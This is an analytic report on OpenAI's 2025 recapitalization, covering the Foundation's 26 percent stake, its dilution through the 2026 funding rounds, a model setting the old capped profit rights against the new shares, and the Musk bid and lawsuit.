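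Control is hard to price. The filing's two amounts account for the full $167 billion, so the Foundation apparently gave its Class N stock no separate value. A veto over a sale could be worth a lot to an ordinary owner, who could demand a higher price for approving the sale. But the Foundation must use its veto for the mission, and it must give Bonta 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The Foundation's control could also make the ordinary shares less valuable. Aguilar and Bracy warn that investors face risks when the company is controlled by a charity that must put its mission above the share price, and investors who agree may pay less for the shares.

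The free services also have limits. The Foundation must use OpenAI's research and intellectual property in ways that preserve their value, so it probably could not give away OpenAI's most advanced models, even if it thought that would help the public. But the services are more secure than an ordinary donation, because OpenAI Group cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The benefit depends on how much the Foundation asks for. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

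### The stake after the 2026 funding rounds

The Foundation's shares have gained value since the recapitalization but now represent a smaller part of the company. In March 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the latest funding round had grown to $120 billion, according to Claw Times. KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* that the company was worth $852 billion by May.

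If the $852 billion includes the new cash, as such figures usually do, the new investors got about 14 percent of the company and the Foundation's stake fell from 26 percent to about 22 percent, worth roughly $190 billion. That is close to Not For Private Gain's September figure of nearly $200 billion. It is also consistent with May testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who put the Foundation's stake at over $150 billion and said employees held about 25 percent of the shares, according to askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. The 22 percent is an estimate, and shares issued to employees since October 2025 could have reduced the stake further.

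Dilution does not reduce the value of the Foundation's stake if new investors pay a fair price, because the Foundation then owns a smaller percentage of a company with more cash. The Foundation held 26 percent of a company worth $732 billion before this round and 22 percent of one worth $852 billion after it, which is the same amount, allowing for rounding. The Foundation loses value if OpenAI sells shares too cheaply or gives employees more stock than their work is worth. It also gets a smaller share of any later gains. Two more rounds that each sold 14 percent of the company would reduce its stake to between 16 and 17 percent.

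The Foundation could lose much more under OpenAI's suggestion that AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not made clear where its own 5 percent would come from. At a valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $43 billion. The Foundation would lose roughly $9.5 billion if OpenAI issued new shares, which would spread the loss across all owners, and the full $43 billion if the shares came from the Foundation alone.

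A stock market listing would give the shares a public price. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public but said the timing was undecided, according to Inside Philanthropy. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that the company was considering a valuation approaching $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a 22 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion. That valuation is far from certain. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections.

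Until then, the Foundation has great wealth but much less cash. OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends soon, since it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to Zitron's figures. The Foundation could borrow against its shares or sell some privately, but private sales require buyers and often the company's permission. After a listing, large existing owners usually must wait about six months to sell, and a big sale could lower the price of their remaining shares.

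The Foundation's grants are still small beside its assets. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported in March that it had pledged $1 billion in grants over the next year. By December it had approved that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网, which does not say where the cash came from. Not For Private Gain pointed out that private foundations must pay out 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be about $10 billion on a $200 billion stake. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not legally a private foundation. To give at that rate, it would probably have to sell billions of dollars of OpenAI shares every year.

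## The dispute over whether the charity got too little

The main complaint about the recapitalization is that the nonprofit gave up all of OpenAI's profits above the caps in exchange for 26 percent of the shares. Whether that was a bad deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes.

### The lost profits

A simple model compares the old rights with the new shares. Let *V* be what OpenAI turns out to be worth, and *C* the value at which everyone with a profit cap has reached it (the sum called *K* earlier). Assume that the nonprofit's own capped share was 2 percent, as Reuters reported. If *V* is above *C*, the old rights are worth

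0.02*C* + (*V* − *C*).

If *V* is below *C*, the old rights are worth only 0.02*V*. The new shares are worth 0.26*V* whether *V* is above or below *C*, so the old rights are worth more only when *V* is more than about 1.32 times *C*. The last column of the table uses Levine's rough estimate of $272 billion for *C*.

| OpenAI's value | Old rights | New shares | Old and new if *C* is $272 billion |
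|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*C* | 0.01*C* | 0.13*C* | $2.7 billion and $35 billion |
| 1.32*C* | 0.34*C* | 0.34*C* | About $94 billion each |
| 10*C* | 9.02*C* | 2.60*C* | $2.45 trillion and $707 billion |

OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in October 2025 was an average over good and bad outcomes, and the old rights gained far more from the good ones. Suppose *C* is $272 billion and OpenAI will be worth either half of *C* or ten times *C*. The better outcome must have a 14 percent chance for the average to be $500 billion. On average, the old rights would then have been worth about $348 billion and the new shares $130 billion.

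That result is close to the view of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and saw a plausible case for over $500 billion. The higher figure would be possible only at a valuation above $500 billion, because even if the nonprofit had owned all of a $500 billion company, it would have lost $370 billion by exchanging it for 26 percent.

Some critics imagine much larger profits. Obsolete cited work by the economist Anton Korinek, whose assumptions would make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion if it built AGI. Under the old profit caps, most of that would go to the nonprofit. Zvi called this calculation "deeply silly", partly because profits would not keep growing in proportion. He still thought that most of the money OpenAI might make would come from scenarios where its profits passed $1 trillion.

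The model's result depends heavily on *C*, and Zvi himself thought Levine's estimate of it was too low. According to an unconfirmed report in two publications, the caps were due to rise by 20 percent a year. If so, *C* would be six times as large after ten years, and the old rights in the two-outcome example would be worth about $153 billion, only slightly more than the new shares. After 15 years, *C* would exceed even the better outcome, and the old rights would be worth about $10 billion, less than the new shares, which would reverse the answer.

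The model also leaves out the warrant, which would pay nothing in this example because $2.72 trillion is well below the value at which it starts to pay. Obsolete relayed a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" if OpenAI reached $5 trillion. That is more than the formula inferred earlier would give, so the formula may understate the warrant's value. The warrant would still not close the gap if *C* were $272 billion, because at $5 trillion the old rights would be worth $4.7 trillion and the Foundation's 26 percent stake $1.3 trillion.

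The new shares can give the Foundation money to spend sooner than its old claim could. That claim paid out only after everyone else had received their full capped returns, which could have taken decades. The Foundation can sell shares once OpenAI is listed.

Both sides of the comparison leave out control and the growth that new capital allows. OpenAI's best argument is that the company would have been smaller under the old structure. Its lawyers pointed to competitors that did not have the same difficulty raising money, such as Meta, which planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and Google, which planned to spend $75 billion. But in the best outcomes, the growth would have to be very large to make up for the Foundation's lost claim. If OpenAI would have been worth ten times *C* under the old structure, it would have to be worth about 3.5 times that under the new one for the Foundation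 to break even. If it would have been worth twice *C*, it would have to be worth about twice that.

Critics doubt that the caps held back fundraising. Obsolete quoted the Chicago economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that a cap of 100 times an investment "does not really constrain" a company's ability to raise money. This argument is weaker for later investors, who had much lower caps. Zvi made a better argument, that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and left the caps on old investments in place. That would have met the need for new capital without giving past investors more than they had agreed to. But Microsoft had the power to block the deal and could have refused to cooperate.

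Altman gave a different reason for dropping the caps. In the letter to staff that Obsolete quotes, he wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition does lower the chance of enormous profits, and so lowers the value of a claim that pays only if profits are enormous. Obsolete answered, much as Chan Loui had reasoned, that investors would not fight caps they never expected to reach. Both points have some force, since a claim can become less valuable and still be worth a great deal.

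### The lost control

Shortly before the deal closed, Zvi argued that a fair market exchange would leave the nonprofit with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. He based this partly on the control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to run a company. Obsolete reported that he thought this premium alone should entitle the nonprofit to 20 to 40 percent.

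OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would keep control, so nobody had to pay for it. Its lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the new company's directors, and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". If that is right, the nonprofit is not owed a control premium. Subtracting that premium of 20 to 40 points from a 50 percent stake leaves 10 to 30 percent for the profit rights, and the Foundation's 26 percent is towards the top of that range.

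But the nonprofit did lose some control. Not For Private Gain called the new powers "a significant downgrade" from the old ones, under which the nonprofit's board could manage the business directly and put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. The mission now has that priority only in decisions about safety and security. The group cited lobbying as one area where shareholders' interests can now count.

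How much that loss was worth depends on how well the old control worked. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, said the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. If he is right, the nonprofit gave up little of practical value in October 2025, though a buyer willing to use its legal rights might still have paid a high price for them.

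Zvi's later assessment also weakens the argument for a large control premium. After reading the two states' terms, he was "reasonably happy" with the provisions on control and thought that, if they lasted, they would matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits. He worried, though, that giving up money would make it easier to take away control later. He said his estimate of a loss above $250 billion would hold even if the nonprofit's new powers were as strong as its old ones. The case against the price therefore depends mostly on the profits above the caps.

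### Calls for disclosure and an independent valuation

Not For Private Gain was more cautious than Zvi. It said a full assessment was impossible without knowing the current caps, and that its overall view depended largely on the warrant's terms. It would be pleased if the shares and warrant together matched the expected value of the old rights under the projections OpenAI had shown investors. It thought this unlikely, and said anything less would be a loss for the public.

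OpenAI could fairly answer that private companies rarely publish their investors' contracts, and that two attorneys general were able to ask for them. That answer would be more convincing if either state had published its conclusions about the price. Outsiders can now infer a probable value for the warrant from the Foundation's tax filing, but the caps, which matter more, are still secret.

Public Citizen objected before the deal was final. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent the day after OpenAI announced a stake of more than $100 billion, Weissman wrote that even this amount "requires scrutiny and may be insufficient". He proposed that the attorneys general price the caps by estimating what OpenAI would be worth with them in place and subtracting that from its $500 billion valuation. He argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the difference.

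This method doesn't correctly measure what the nonprofit lost, because removing the caps moves future profits from the nonprofit to investors and may also make the whole company more valuable by attracting capital. If the valuation covers everyone's claims, including the nonprofit's, the transfer cancels out and the method measures only the change in the company's total value. If the valuation covers only investors' claims, the method adds the two effects together and overstates the nonprofit's loss. Weissman was right, though, that the high prices investors paid in 2025 are poor evidence of what the old claims were worth, because those investors expected the caps to be removed.

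Weissman cared even more about who received the money. Public Citizen wanted the states to reject the plan and dissolve the nonprofit, or at least to send the payment to new, independent charities. It argued that a foundation under OpenAI's influence would use its grants to promote the company. On this view, even a fair payment to the OpenAI Foundation would not help the public much.

The coalition behind the April 2025 petition to Bonta, whose campaign became EyesOnOpenAI, similarly asked him to have the nonprofit's charitable assets properly valued and distributed to charities "fully independent of OpenAI". OpenAI's lawyers gave their usual reply that control was not changing hands, but this did not explain why the profit rights needed no independent valuation.

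### Musk's bid

The petitioners had pointed to a $97.4 billion bid made in February 2025 by a group of investors led by Musk's AI company, xAI. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes it as a bid for the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit. A buyer of those assets would have gained both the nonprofit's profit rights and its control of the business.

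OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid. Taylor said that OpenAI was not for sale and called the bid an attempt by Musk to disrupt a competitor. OpenAI's lawyers later told Bonta that the bid was not genuine, citing an offer by Musk's lawyers to withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. They added that even a genuine bid would have been irrelevant because control was not changing hands. DW reported that Taylor also testified about the bid at the 2026 trial.

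The Foundation's $130 billion in shares is worth a third more than Musk offered, but OpenAI's valuation had risen to $500 billion in the meantime. Musk's bid was 62 percent of the $157 billion at which investors had last valued OpenAI. The same share of $500 billion would be $310 billion, which would suggest that the Foundation got far too little, but the $157 billion valuation was already out of date. The bid was 29 percent of the $340 billion at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money. The same share of $500 billion would be $143 billion, only $13 billion more than the Foundation's shares are worth, and Musk's price included control, most of which the Foundation kept.

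Musk's rejected bid does not set a strict minimum price, because he might have paid extra to weaken a competitor, and a charity can refuse a high offer if the buyer would harm its mission. But directors who turned down $97.4 billion could not easily justify giving up the same rights for much less, and the $30 billion under discussion in January would have looked indefensible. By October the nonprofit was getting more than Musk had offered and keeping control, so the bid is weak evidence that the final price was too low.

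### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit never tested the price in court, though it had seemed likely to. In January 2026, Musk claimed that OpenAI had gained between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion from his early contributions and Microsoft between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Musk Seeks up to $134 Billion From OpenAI And Microsoft* (2026).

In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) explained how Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, calculated OpenAI's part of these sums. He multiplied the for-profit company's value by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the portion he credited to Musk, which was 50 to 75 percent. His results imply that he valued the nonprofit's stake at about $131 billion to $146 billion, close to the figure OpenAI had published. He treated the stake as a gain that the nonprofit owed to Musk and did not ask whether it should have been larger, so the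 sums did not measure what the charity had lost.

Three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) said he wanted nothing for himself and asked that all improper gains go to the charity and that the judge unwind the recapitalization. OpenAI objected that he was now suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already ruled he had no right to do. By the time Altman testified in May, Musk was seeking up to $150 billion for the nonprofit, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

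The trial was a poor place to examine the 2025 price. In March, when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked about the recapitalization, Musk's lawyer said he would mention that it had happened but not go into much detail. OpenAI quoted a deposition in which Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, said his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier restructurings. That weakens the criticism he made of the recapitalization at the trial.

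Gonzalez Rogers also barred witnesses from telling the jury what Jennings and Bonta had decided, though they could mention that OpenAI had negotiated with both offices. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers would have had no one to cross-examine. The ruling kept OpenAI from using the states' decisions as proof that the deal was fair, and meant the court learned nothing about Moelis's work.

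On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The judge accepted the verdict, leaving nothing to decide in a planned second phase on remedies.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge considered the time limit a question of fact and saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings, so his chances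 look poor. If he won, a new trial would still be mainly about promises made to him years earlier.

### The defence, and who could still sue

OpenAI defends the exchange as a way to pursue its mission. Its lawyers called it "a continuation and evolution of a mission-driven, socially responsible nonprofit" and said it would give the charity "more immediate access to capital". They argued that investors' and employees' gains were a legitimate cost of building safe AGI, and compared OpenAI to the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that owns the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison supports the idea of a charity controlling a business, but it is less helpful for judging whether OpenAI's charity got enough, because the Mozilla Foundation did not exchange its claim on the company's profits for a minority stake.

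Jennings has not published an answer to the claim that 26 percent was too little. Her public defence has concentrated on control and safety. She said that the nonprofit would "retain control and oversight" of the new company, that directors could not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety issues, and that a committee of the nonprofit could stop the release of a model. OpenAI's charter commits it to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI, and Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office who called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Jennings also said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if OpenAI broke its commitments.

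Criticism continued through 2026, and EyesOnOpenAI kept pressing California to enforce its agreement, but neither it nor Not For Private Gain has a clear way to challenge the price in court. Bonta refused in April 2025 to let Musk sue in the state's name, and the federal court would not let him sue for the nonprofit. Musk lost under a three-year time limit, which has not yet run out for a claim about the October 2025 price. But the people best placed to bring such a claim are the nonprofit's directors, who approved the deal unanimously, and the two attorneys general, who agreed not to oppose it.
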